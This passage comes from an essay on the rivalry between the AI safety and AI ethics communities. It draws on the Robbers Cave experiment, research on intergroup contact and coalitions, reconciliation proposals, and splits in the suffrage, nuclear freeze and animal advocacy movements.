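The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone. They shut off the camp's water supply and piled boulders on the valve, so that thirsty boys from both groups had to find and clear the blockage. Later the groups pooled their money to rent a film and pulled together on a rope to start a stalled food truck. After the first success, the boys were quarrelling again by their next meal. They began to mix freely only after several shared tasks. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a five-dollar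 prize on malted milks for all 20 remaining boys.

The researchers also asked the boys to name their friends, say whom they disliked most, and rate both groups on words such as "brave" and "sneaky":

| Measure | After the tournament | After the shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles** | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| **Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers** | 7.5% | 23.2% |
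| **Rattlers' dislikes that were Eagles** | 75% | 15% |
| **Eagles' dislikes that were Rattlers** | 95% | 47.1% |
| **Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable** | 53% | 4.5% |
| **Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable** | 76.9% | 22.6% |

The Eagles changed less than the Rattlers. Mason had become their leader during the tournament and wanted them to keep doing things by themselves. He kept much of his standing, but fewer boys followed him in this. People who became prominent by criticising the other AI community may have a similar reason to want the quarrel to continue.

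### What the researchers did to the boys

The failure of contact is weaker evidence against contact than it seems. All seven meetings took place in under two days, just after a flag-burning, and most lasted an hour or less. The shared goals came later, after tempers had had more time to cool, and there was no second pair of groups without shared goals for comparison. The experiment is also a single case, regardless of the number of boys, because it included only two groups.

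The larger criticism is that the researchers did much to create the conflict. For *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) interviewed former campers and staff and read the records. Staff supplied matches for the flag-burning, and the cooks threatened to quit over the swearing and food fights that the researchers tolerated. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, told Perry that the researchers let the Eagles win the tournament because some of the boys were homesick and might have left if they lost.

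Sherif had run two earlier camps, and neither ended in peace between the groups. At the first, in 1949, a softball match against an outside team united them only briefly. In 1953 the staff had so much trouble starting a fight that some pulled down a tent, hoping the boys who slept in it would blame the other group. When one team congratulated its beaten opponents, a counsellor called the winners "soft". Then a boy found a notebook of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment. According to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, Sherif at first admitted that the boys' discovery had ended the study, but later blamed "unfavorable conditions" and errors of judgement.

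Perry acknowledges in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018) that the men's memories were often hazy, that the men were not a representative sample, and that the book about the camps includes some invented dialogue. But the adults' interference is well documented, and it weakens the claim that competition alone turned ordinary boys into enemies. The boys at the 1953 camp competed for prizes and still behaved well until adults intervened.

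The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the staff in Muzafer Sherif's summer camp experiments were a third group, alongside the two groups of boys. The boys watched the adults closely, and may have made friends partly because the men in charge had stopped encouraging them to fight. In AI, funders and companies have some of the same power, since they can reward researchers for attacking each other or for working together.

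Shared goals are still worth trying, but they are hard to find in AI. In the Robbers Cave experiment, every boy could turn a tap and see that there was no water, whereas safety and ethics researchers disagree about whether extinction is a danger. A shared goal would have to be something both groups already want, such as outside audits of AI companies, and that neither could get alone.

### Whether meeting the other side helps

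The psychologist Gordon Allport argued for contact between groups in *The Nature of Prejudice*, published the year the Robbers Cave camp took place. He worried that some meetings would simply confirm which group had higher status. He thought contact should work best under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share goals, they cooperate, and the authorities support the contact. The meals and films at Robbers Cave met at most two of these conditions, so Allport would have expected them to fail.

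For a long time, the evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice looked excellent. In 2006, Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants and found that contact typically reduced prejudice, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Prejudice also fell towards members of the other group whom participants had never met. Allport's conditions seemed to help but were not essential.

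Most of those studies compared people who already had contact with people who did not, and less prejudiced people are more likely to seek contact. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. The average effect across the 27 that qualified was almost the same, at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.55). But larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. None of the experiments on contact between races included anyone over 25.

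To address the problem of missing results, Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tracked down 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants. In the 25 that separated the effect of contact from the rest of the programme, prejudice fell by only 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Face-to-face programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better.

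The Norwegian army came close to Allport's ideal conditions for contact between groups. It assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of training, with equal rank, common tasks and officers in charge. Men who shared a room with women held more egalitarian views afterwards than men who did not, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

Contact improves people's feelings about those they meet more than their feelings about the wider group. Salma Mousa (2020) put Iraqi Christians, many of whom had fled the Islamic State, on football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Six months after the league ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or give to a charity that served both groups. Someone in AI safety could likewise enjoy writing a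 paper with an ethics researcher and still think poorly of FAccT.

Some of the experiments support Sherif's idea that groups need to depend on each other. In an earlier study, Lowe assigned Indian men to cricket teams and found that playing alongside men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them did not and may have made things worse. A public debate between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher is more like playing against the other side. In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh (2023) found that working with Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes only in jobs that required constant coordination, although mixed teams were less productive in those jobs.

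None of the 41 experiments involved rival groups of researchers. Their participants differed in ways such as religion, caste, nationality or party, and contact could show them that the others were decent people. Safety and ethics researchers may already know that about each other. If they dislike the other side's research agenda rather than its people, friendly contact gives them no reason to change their minds.

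### One community or two

Contact and shared goals may work by changing which group people think they belong to. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed this idea in the 1990s as the common ingroup identity model. Social identity theory holds that people favour their own group, so if two groups come to see themselves as one, each should treat the other more favourably. The Rattlers and Eagles would see themselves as campers, and safety and ethics researchers would see themselves as people who want companies to develop AI responsibly.

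People may resent a shared identity if it means losing their smaller group. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2000) tested this with Australian students of the humanities and of maths and science, a division similar to the one in AI. They reminded some students only that they all attended the same university, some only of their own subject area, and some of both. Bias was strongest among students reminded only of the university, and weaker among those reminded of both identities, a combination psychologists call a dual identity.

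One explanation is that the shared identity threatened the distinctiveness of the students' own subject. This would be a particular danger in AI, where the pause letter's friendly citation of "Stochastic Parrots" drew an angry reply. A dual identity would let someone be an ethics researcher and also a member of a wider field, without accepting that the two are the same.

A dual identity can also cause problems. Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel (1999) argued that members of each subgroup tend to treat their own qualities as the standard for the whole group. In a later German study, riders of different kinds of motorcycle each thought their own group was more typical of bikers in general. Researchers in both AI communities might accept the label "responsible AI", then judge the other side irresponsible because it never interviews the people a system affects, or never tests whether a model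 is deceptive.

The stronger group usually has less to fear from a merger. In American studies, Dovidio and colleagues found that white people tended to prefer a single common identity, while members of minorities tended to prefer a dual one, in which they kept their group identity alongside the shared one. If the same pattern holds in AI, the side that expects to set the merged field's agenda will be keener on merging.

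### Five proposals

The earliest detailed proposal for reconciling the two groups would nearly merge them. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, divided the field into "presentists", who focus on near-term AI, and "futurists", who focus on long-term AI. He suggested replacing this division with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, whether now or later, and "intellectualists", who build it because it is interesting. Presentists and futurists would both be societalists, and could work together to change the norms of computer science, make AI designs more beneficial and improve policy.

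Baum's proposal assumes that the rivalry is largely a matter of identity and that a better grouping would weaken it. It also assumes that the total amount of attention is not fixed, since Baum expected each side to gain when the other got people interested in AI's effects on society. Its weakness is that it would reconcile the two sides by giving them a new shared opponent. Sherif and colleagues decided against using a common enemy at Robbers Cave because it would only widen the conflict, and the effect had been brief when they tried it in 1949.

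In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects appear and how long they last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Research on whether today's recommendation algorithms could do lasting damage to democracy, for example, is near-term in the technology it studies and long-term in the effects it considers. They wanted researchers to state their priorities on each dimension rather than choose a camp.

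On this view, the rivalry is a real disagreement that crude categories have made look bigger than it is. Clearer descriptions would help a student who has heard only the caricatures, but they would help less with people like those in the forecasting study, who understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

In their 2021 paper, Stix and Maas assumed that disagreement would last. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons without trying to resolve that difference. For example, two judges may agree that a defendant should go free, one out of concern for rights and the other out of concern for consequences. Stix and Maas suggested that researchers could cooperate in this way on protecting public debate from AI-driven manipulation, since that protection matters both to people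 who face manipulation now and to a society that will have to make hard choices later.

Their proposal fits the substantive disagreement account best, and it doesn't require anyone to change their identity. It works well for a demand that is easy to write down, such as outside audits. It is less useful when the partners have to decide what the auditors should look for first, because that choice depends on their reasons for wanting audits.

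In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher responded to the quarrel that followed the open letters. They recommended separating arguments about how likely and serious a particular risk is from arguments about the politics of risk, including who benefits when the public worries about it. An ethics researcher could then say that talk of extinction helps AI companies without implying that extinction is impossible. Sætra and Danaher assumed that the two sides both disagree honestly and compete for attention, and they asked people not to treat one as evidence about the other. But they offered no incentive to comply, and critics can attack their rivals more effectively by mixing the two kinds of argument.

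Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers deal with the tension:

| Mode | What researchers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical confrontation** | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
| **Disengagement** | Avoid the dispute and "focus on the technical work" | Caricatures survive because nobody corrects them |
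| **Compartmentalized coexistence** | Share conferences but keep to separate panels and tasks | Problems that need both kinds of expertise get neglected |
| **Critical bridging** | Set out the disagreements and work together where they can | Some differences may be impossible to bridge |

They think confrontation can help by exposing hidden assumptions and showing whose evidence people treat as authoritative. But they favour critical bridging, such as workshops where opponents argue under agreed rules, joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests that both communities design. They trace the divide to a struggle over scarce money and attention, which they say arises from different views of risk. Their explanation therefore combines status competition with substantive disagreement.

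Bridging could mean connecting communities, worldviews or research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh focus on research problems, such as opaque models and unreliable tests, and expect that joint work on them will eventually bring the communities closer. The Robbers Cave experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because a shared problem is a superordinate goal only if neither side can solve it alone, and both fields have published on opaque models for years without each other's help. A better test of their idea would be an evaluation that a regulator would accept only if both communities had signed it.

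### Two joint projects

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both communities in its name. Stuart Russell, who had advised on the pause letter, led the association from the start. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before an intergovernmental AI summit, and its second at UNESCO's headquarters a year later. It also publishes peer-reviewed proceedings, which AI safety had lacked. Roytburg and Miller's network study appeared in the 2026 volume and was addressed to a community "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment".

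The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarizes the evidence about general-purpose AI, and members of both communities contribute to it. About thirty countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it. The second full edition came out in February 2026, about a year after the first.

Against Allport's four conditions, the two projects score roughly as follows:

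| Condition | IASEAI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal status** | Partly met: both fields are in the name, but the founding leader came from the safety side | Weakly met: only "safety" is in the title, and the chair is a leading safety advocate |
| **Common goals** | Partly met: participants want safe and ethical AI but may mean different things by it | Met: contributors have to finish one document |
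| **Cooperation** | Varies: listening to talks requires none, while running a joint workshop does | Partly met: contributors comment on a shared text, but specialists can keep to their own sections |
| **Support from authorities** | Met: international organisations hosted both conferences | Met: governments commissioned the work |

These scores are judgements, and someone who attended might give different ones. Equal status is the condition most clearly lacking. In an experiment in Mexico, Greene and colleagues (2024) had supporters of rival political parties do a ten-minute task together. Participants became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only when the researchers had told both partners that their answers would count equally. An ethics researcher who contributes one section to a report led by safety researchers may get on well with them and still leave with the same opinion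 of their field.

The report is the stronger of the two on cooperation, because drafting forces people to agree on words. But it was not an ideal superordinate goal. The boys at Robbers Cave needed both groups to get their water back, whereas Bengio and his staff could have produced a report on AI safety without any ethics researchers, although it would have been less balanced and perhaps less credible to governments.

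Conferences also reach only the people who choose to attend, and those who dislike the other community most will stay at home. Psychologists think that meeting a member of a group changes people's view of the whole group mainly when they see that member as typical. The other side may see someone who attends a conference on "safe and ethical AI" as an exception.

### What nobody has measured

There are no published surveys of how participants in IASEAI or the report felt about the other community before and after taking part, so nobody knows whether either project has changed attitudes. There is also no count of the papers in IASEAI's proceedings with authors from both communities. Roytburg and Miller's network can't supply the missing evidence, because it combines six years of papers and leaves out the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest machine learning conferences, where a collaboration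 that began in Paris might have appeared.

Even a careful study might miss a real change. Suppose IASEAI had more applicants than places, chose among them by lottery and later surveyed everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need about

n = 16 / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. For the 0.39 that Paluck, Green and Green found, that is about 105 people in each group. For Lowe's 0.08 it is 2,500, or 5,000 in all, about eight times the estimated technical staff of the whole AI safety field. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce the number needed, but probably not to a size that a conference could manage.

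It would be more practical to measure how people treat those they met. Contact seems to affect that behavior most, as on Mousa's football teams, and co-authorship is public. Researchers could compare the new joint papers of people who won a place in the lottery with those of people who lost, and then check separately whether the winners also began to cite or review work by members of the other community whom they had never met.

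### What reconciliation might hide

Some critics would object to reconciliation even if it worked. If two groups want incompatible things, better feelings between them may lead the weaker one to stop pressing its claims. Tamar Saguy and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The Irony of Harmony*. They divided students into two groups and let one group decide how to split course credits between the two. Beforehand, the groups discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the powerless group expected a fairer split after discussing what they had in common, but the other group favoured itself just as much after either conversation.

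An ethics researcher might have the same experience after a good workshop with people who advise safety funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a similar problem they call superficial co-optation, in which people mention the other community's concerns to deflect criticism without changing their own priorities. For example, a company could invite an ethicist to speak about bias and then release its model on the date it had already planned.

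The *International AI Safety Report* gives this worry some support. Its first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second has no separate section on any of these, because it narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. One sensible reason for the change was to avoid repeating other international work, and the new edition does cover jobs and human autonomy. But ethics researchers who joined to broaden the idea of safety have seen it narrow again, while the report still benefits from having their names on it.

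AI ethics may not always be the weaker side. Safety has more money, but surveys show that the public worries more about present harms, and a merged field that followed public opinion might neglect the risks that safety researchers consider gravest. Still, three of the five proposals, by Baum, by Prunkl and Whittlestone, and by Stix and Maas, came from people with ties to institutes that study catastrophic risk. These ties don't make them insincere, but the pattern fits the finding that stronger groups favor a common identity more than weaker groups do.

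The best protection is to keep the disagreement explicit, as critical bridging and incompletely theorized agreements both try to do. Partners can then say in advance what each expects to get and when it would leave. That is harder than at Robbers Cave, where the water reached both cabins without anyone having to divide it. If the two AI communities together win a new regulator, someone will have to divide its staff between studying discrimination and studying loss of control.

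## Splits in other reform movements

People who want the same reform often fall out with each other. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that people with much in common could do each other "worse or 'worser' wrong than complete strangers" (quoted in Ghaziani and Kretschmer, *Infighting and Insurrection*, 2019). American campaigners for women's votes, opponents of nuclear weapons and animal advocates all split over questions that also divide AI safety and AI ethics, such as whose suffering is most urgent and how far to cooperate with people in power.

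### Votes for women

After the Civil War, the American Equal Rights Association campaigned for Black Americans and women to have the vote. Its members split over the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in February 1869. The amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but not because of sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it for leaving women out. Lucy Stone and the Black leader Frederick Douglass supported it and hoped women would get the vote next.

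At the association's meeting that May, Douglass argued that Black people needed the vote more urgently because mobs were killing them. Someone asked whether this was also true of Black women. Douglass replied that it was, but because they were Black, not because they were women. Within days Stanton and Anthony founded the National Woman Suffrage Association, and in November Stone and her allies founded the American Woman Suffrage Association.

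Most leaders of both associations were white, educated and middle-class, so their backgrounds explain little of the split. They differed more in their friendships and methods. The National was based in New York and had only women as leaders. It wanted a federal amendment and also took up divorce law and working women's pay. The American, based in Boston, had men among its leaders, kept its ties to the anti-slavery movement and tried to win the vote state by state. Race also divided them, because Stanton wrote with contempt about Black and immigrant men who would vote before educated white women.

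Disputes over money had worsened the conflict. In 1867 Kansas held referendums on votes for Black men and votes for women, and the abolitionist Wendell Phillips, who thought Black men should come first, blocked funds that the women's campaign had expected. Short of money, Stanton and Anthony accepted help from George Francis Train, a rich and openly racist businessman who paid for their newspaper, and their old allies were appalled. The two sides later competed for credit too. Stanton, Anthony and Matilda Joslyn Gage published a history of the movement that gave the rival American association a single chapter.

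The original dispute lost its practical point when the states ratified the amendment in 1870, but the associations stayed apart for another twenty years. By then the National was concentrating more on the vote, and younger women, including Stone's daughter Alice Stone Blackwell, were working for a merger, which took effect in February 1890. Gage thought the new association too conservative and left to found another.

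Although the merger reconciled the leaders, it did little for the Black Americans whose claims had started the quarrel. The new association courted white Southerners, and Anthony asked Douglass to stay away from its 1895 convention in Atlanta.

Douglass's argument resembles the case ethics researchers make for giving priority to people AI already harms. But in 1869 both sides could see that neither women nor most Black men had a secure right to vote, and they disagreed about which wrong to fix first. Many ethics researchers, by contrast, deny that the safety community's main concern is a real danger.

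### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined an antinuclear demonstration in New York, according to History News Network, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine out of ten states that held a referendum on it.

Everyone in the peace movement wanted to end the arms race, but they disagreed about how much else to demand. In a draft chapter, *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, Kretschmer describes newcomers who feared nuclear war and wanted a moderate campaign for one achievable goal, pursued through elections and lobbying. Older pacifist groups thought a freeze would leave the causes of war untouched. Some radicals broke into secure sites, beat weapons with hammers and poured their own blood on them. Moderates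 feared that such tactics would alienate the officials they were lobbying. As the two wings fought for control of the movement, progress stalled and distrust grew.

The social differences were partly between newcomers and veterans, and partly about race and class. *The American Peace Movements* criticizes the Freeze for drawing its leaders mostly from the white middle class, although Black voters supported its referendums and 20 national unions endorsed it. Feminists who joined in the early 1980s had to confront white leaders' insensitivity about race. Kretschmer calls those fights painful but necessary.

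The factions competed for members, money and press coverage. Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that peace groups set up in 1977, attracted many local environmental groups that were mainly worried about nuclear power. These groups soon outnumbered the founders and got far more press coverage, and they pushed the coalition to oppose nuclear power as well as weapons. The founders had wanted the movement to grow, but they lost control of it as more groups joined. Ethics researchers who had criticised language models before ChatGPT had a similar experience in 2023, when newcomers with a different message got the headlines.

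In November 1987, the Freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older organisation founded to oppose nuclear testing, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Peace Action Records*. EBSCO's reference article calls the result the largest peace organisation in American history. But both groups were moderate and had similar goals, so their merger did not reconcile moderates with radicals, and the pacifist groups carried on separately.

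Even the moderates quarrelled over the merger booklet, which included an essay on the importance of the Left and the working class to the peace movement. *Autobiographical Notes*, a memoir by the activist who wrote the essay, quotes the pacifist leader Homer Jack's complaint that this history "repels the middle", the people Jack thought the movement most needed.

### What activists argue about

The sociologist Robert Benford studied such arguments among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, through observation, interviews and documents, and published the results in 1993. He was interested in frames, the ways activists present a problem so that people will see it as they do. Benford and Snow later summarised the study in *Framing and Social Movements* (2000), including its three kinds of "frame dispute", which concern what is wrong, what to do about it, and how to present it so that as many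 people as possible will join.

| Kind of dispute | In the disarmament movement | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | Should activists blame the arms industry's power, or particular politicians and policies? | Is the danger the AI system, or the company that builds and sells it? |
| **Remedy** | Should they ask for a freeze, or for an end to the causes of war? | Should governments stop the largest training runs, or regulate existing products? |
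| **Presentation** | Will praise for the Left put off moderate voters? | Does talk of extinction win support for regulation, or teach people to fear the wrong thing? |

The textbook chapter *The Role of Ideas* describes the diagnosis example, which comes from Austin. The other two disarmament examples come from the national movement.

Benford found frame disputes throughout the Austin movement. These disputes affected which groups worked together, how the movement organised itself and how its members saw themselves. The most radical and most moderate groups fought most, both internally and with other groups. According to Kretschmer, they eventually fell apart when they could not settle their differences.

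Disputes used up some groups' resources and halted their work, but they energised other groups and, even when they caused splits, could unite the people who remained. Ghaziani and Kretschmer add that disagreement helped activists divide the work of persuasion, with different groups developing different messages. For example, a church group could talk about morality while scientists explained the damage a warhead would do to a city.

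One city's movement cannot show how often quarrels help or harm movements in general, but the distinction is still useful for AI because disputes about presentation should be the easiest to live with. Two groups that want the same law can use different messages for different audiences, but groups that disagree about the diagnosis may want different laws, and better messages won't resolve that. The open letters of 2023 contained all three kinds of dispute, which is one reason the agreement on watermarks and audits did so little to calm people down.

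### Animal advocates who never reunited

Animal advocates share the aim of ending cruelty to animals, but disagree about whether people may use animals at all. Welfare reformers campaign for improvements such as more space for hens. Many of them would also like people to stop eating animals, but think this must happen in stages. Abolitionists want to end all use of animals and ask people to become vegan. Their best-known theorist, the law professor Gary Francione, argues that reforms make consumers feel comfortable about eating animals and so help the industry survive.

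In January 1992 the magazine *The Animals' Agenda* published both sides. Francione and the philosopher Tom Regan argued that the movement's methods had to match its goal. Ingrid Newkirk, a co-founder of the campaign group PETA, replied that total victory, like checkmate, cannot come in one move.

The reformers have large charities with lawyers, fundraisers and staff who negotiate with companies, while many abolitionists work in small volunteer groups or universities. Francione accuses the charities of choosing campaigns they can win because victories bring in donations. The funding gap widened in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, began paying for campaigns against caging hens.

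Working with companies has caused particular anger. In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer and more than a dozen animal organisations wrote to thank the supermarket chain Whole Foods for its new welfare standards. Abolitionists saw this as praise for a business that sold meat. The equivalent question in AI is whether a company's safety team makes its products less dangerous or merely makes the company look responsible. In both cases, the answer depends partly on facts that are hard to establish, such as what the company would have done without its critics' help.

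Animal advocates are still split between reformers and abolitionists. In 2018, California voters easily passed a law against the tight confinement of farm animals, although some animal groups campaigned against it. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about a tenth in 2016 to about two fifths by 2024. Reformers therefore made gains without abolitionists' agreement, but those gains don't refute the abolitionists, who would say that hens in better conditions are still being used for their eggs.

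### When radicals help moderates

A radical faction can affect a moderate one even if the two never speak. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines such effects as the ways radicals' actions harm or help the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. An official who refuses to meet moderates may become willing after seeing the radicals, or may decide that the whole movement is dangerous. In a 1984 study of the civil rights movement, Haines found that outside donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) likewise found that conflict within the Texas women's movement could help it win an equal rights amendment by producing a radical flank effect.

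Cause and effect are hard to establish from history. For example, radicals may turn to violence because moderates are already winning, which would make the violence look like the reason for the moderates' success. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, in which 1,116 Americans read about animal rights groups and 1,656 read about climate groups.

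Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied both the tactics and the goals of the first. In the animal rights experiment, its activists either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The group wanted either less cruelty on farms or an end to all use of animals. In the climate experiment, activists either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. They wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. All participants read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

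| Average rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Support for the first group (animal rights, 1–7)** | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| **Support for the moderate group (animal rights, 1–7)** | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| **Support for the moderate group (climate, 100-point scale)** | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| **Willingness to act for the moderate group (climate, 100-point scale)** | 48.9 | 53.1 |

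Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme, which led people to identify with it and support it more. Its support rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Radical goals made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment.

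The design probably favoured a contrast between the groups, because participants read about one straight after the other. Nobody in the experiments tried to convince them that the two groups were the same, as a movement's opponents often do. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues later reported mixed results from two more experiments, on protests about a British university's catering and about fracking in the United States.

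Nobody has tested whether either AI community acts as a radical flank for the other, but it seems unlikely. Both work mostly through papers, letters and meetings, and in Simpson and colleagues' experiments only radical tactics clearly helped moderates. A demand to stop training powerful AI is a radical goal rather than a tactic, so on this evidence it wouldn't do much to help an ethics group that wants audits. Stop AI, a small protest group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to a radical flank. It could make other safety organisations look either moderate by comparison or fanatical.

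It is also hard to say which community is the radical one, because Haines defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's goals, language and tactics seem to outsiders, and different audiences may disagree. A voter may find talk of extinction more extreme than a complaint about biased software, while a company may prefer a warning about future machines to a law that makes it pay for its training data now.

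This research suggests another reason for the angry reply to the pause letter. Simpson and colleagues think moderates may gain more by publicly distancing themselves from radicals, and may suffer if opponents persuade the public that the two belong together. If ethics researchers feared that warnings of extinction would make every critic of AI look foolish, keeping their distance was a sensible tactic. They may also have acted out of loyalty to their group, and we cannot tell from the reply which motive mattered more.

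### Allies in industry

AI safety also differs from most reform movements in its choice of partners. Campos and Schiff observe that it formed close ties with AI companies but largely failed to build a coalition with AI ethics, which they consider a more natural ally. They borrow a comparison from Scott Alexander, who asked readers to imagine environmental activists and oil executives as close friends.

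The AI safety movement has long had ties to the leading AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics within the safety community say that the grant sped up dangerous research, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its safety work. These ties helped make the 2023 statement on extinction front-page news, because the heads of the leading companies signed it. Campos and Schiff warn that the ties may also make safety organisations reluctant to fund anything the companies would consider hostile.

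To explain the alliance, Campos and Schiff draw on Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, a review that identifies five factors in whether organisations join forces. Applied to AI, they suggest the following:

| Factor | Safety community and AI companies | Safety community and ethics community |
|---|---|---|
| **Social ties** | Many friends, former colleagues and shared investors | Few people with close ties on both sides |
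| **Organisation** | Professional leaders who can make commitments | Many independent academics whom nobody can commit |
| **Ideology, culture and identity** | A shared belief that very powerful AI is coming | Shared support for regulation, but opposing views of extinction risk and the companies |
| **Political opportunities and threats** | Governments wanted advice from both after ChatGPT | Governments wanted advice, but often treated bias and catastrophe as separate subjects |
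| **Resources** | Donors on one side, models and computing power on the other | Much more money on the safety side |

The table's entries are judgements, and the first column describes the safety community's best-connected members better than it describes members who criticise the companies. Even so, the table makes the community's alliance with industry less surprising. Groups also cooperate for reasons other than a common opponent or a shared policy, and the safety community and the companies had most of those reasons.

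In the research that Van Dyke and Amos review, personal ties matter a great deal to whether groups work together. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations never joined them, partly because nobody belonged to both groups and could explain why the strike mattered to feminists. The few researchers who work in both AI communities could explain each community's concerns to the other, but the role requires people who can bring an organisation with them, which a co-author usually can't do.

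Shared beliefs also make coalitions easier, though how much agreement a coalition needs depends on how closely the partners work together. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, at first disagreed about women's proper role and did not cooperate, but they began to after suffragists argued that women had special knowledge to bring to politics. But in the late nineteenth century the union campaigned for clean food alongside farmers who feared big business and consumers' groups that wanted to protect the home, and none of them had to accept the others' reasons. A loose alliance like this would suit AI safety and AI ethics better than a merger.

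A shared threat can create such an alliance. Gay men and lesbians worked together much more once they faced AIDS and the rise of the Christian Right. But alliances that depend on a threat may not outlast it. An American antiwar coalition fell apart after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. Campaigners who have recently begun making joint demands on AI companies could also split if a government grants the demands that matter to only one side.

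Coalitions are risky for a partner with much less money than the other. The Ogoni people of Nigeria won the support of Greenpeace and Amnesty International partly by shifting their emphasis from indigenous rights and autonomy, their main goal, to pollution and economic exploitation. An ethics organisation that wanted money from a safety funder might similarly describe its work on surveillance as protection against catastrophe. It would gain a powerful ally but might find it harder to return to its original subject.

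Campos and Schiff also compare the safety community with environmentalism and animal welfare. Those movements presented their causes early on as social problems that ordinary people could act on, by changing what they ate or joining a protest. The safety community presented AI risk as a technical problem, which left most people with nothing to do. It also relied on a few rich donors, as became clear after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried. Nobody can count the catastrophes that AI safety has prevented, whereas environmentalists can measure carbon emissions or water quality to see if they are succeeding.

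One example is Henry Spira, an animal campaigner who had little money but won concessions from large companies. He threatened firms like Revlon with damaging advertisements and demonstrations, while talking regularly with their employees about what they could change. In AI, the critics who apply pressure and the insiders who negotiate often belong to rival communities, and neither group trusts the other to do its part. Their efforts could still work together without any agreement, but nobody can decide when AI ethics critics will stop applying pressure, as Spira could with his advertisements.

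### How far the comparisons go

The suffragists had a single association before they split, whereas AI safety and AI ethics developed separately and have never shared an organisation, so "reconciliation" is a slightly misleading word for bringing them together. Research on how separate groups form coalitions therefore fits them better than research on schisms.

Both communities are also partly academic fields. The suffrage associations could negotiate terms and vote to merge, but no committee has the power to merge FAccT with LessWrong. Scholars also have reasons to keep disagreeing that campaigners lack. Two fields that argue for twenty years may be testing each other's claims, whereas a campaign that argues with its allies for that long may be wasting its members' money. Researchers also build careers on such arguments, which would continue even if a law satisfied both communities.

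The safety community's ties to industry have no close parallel in the suffrage movement. Disarmament groups recruited insiders, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, to make their case more credible, but these men had left the defence establishment. Many safety researchers still work for the companies whose products they consider dangerous. Animal charities that negotiate with food companies are a closer match, although their staff do not usually work for egg producers.

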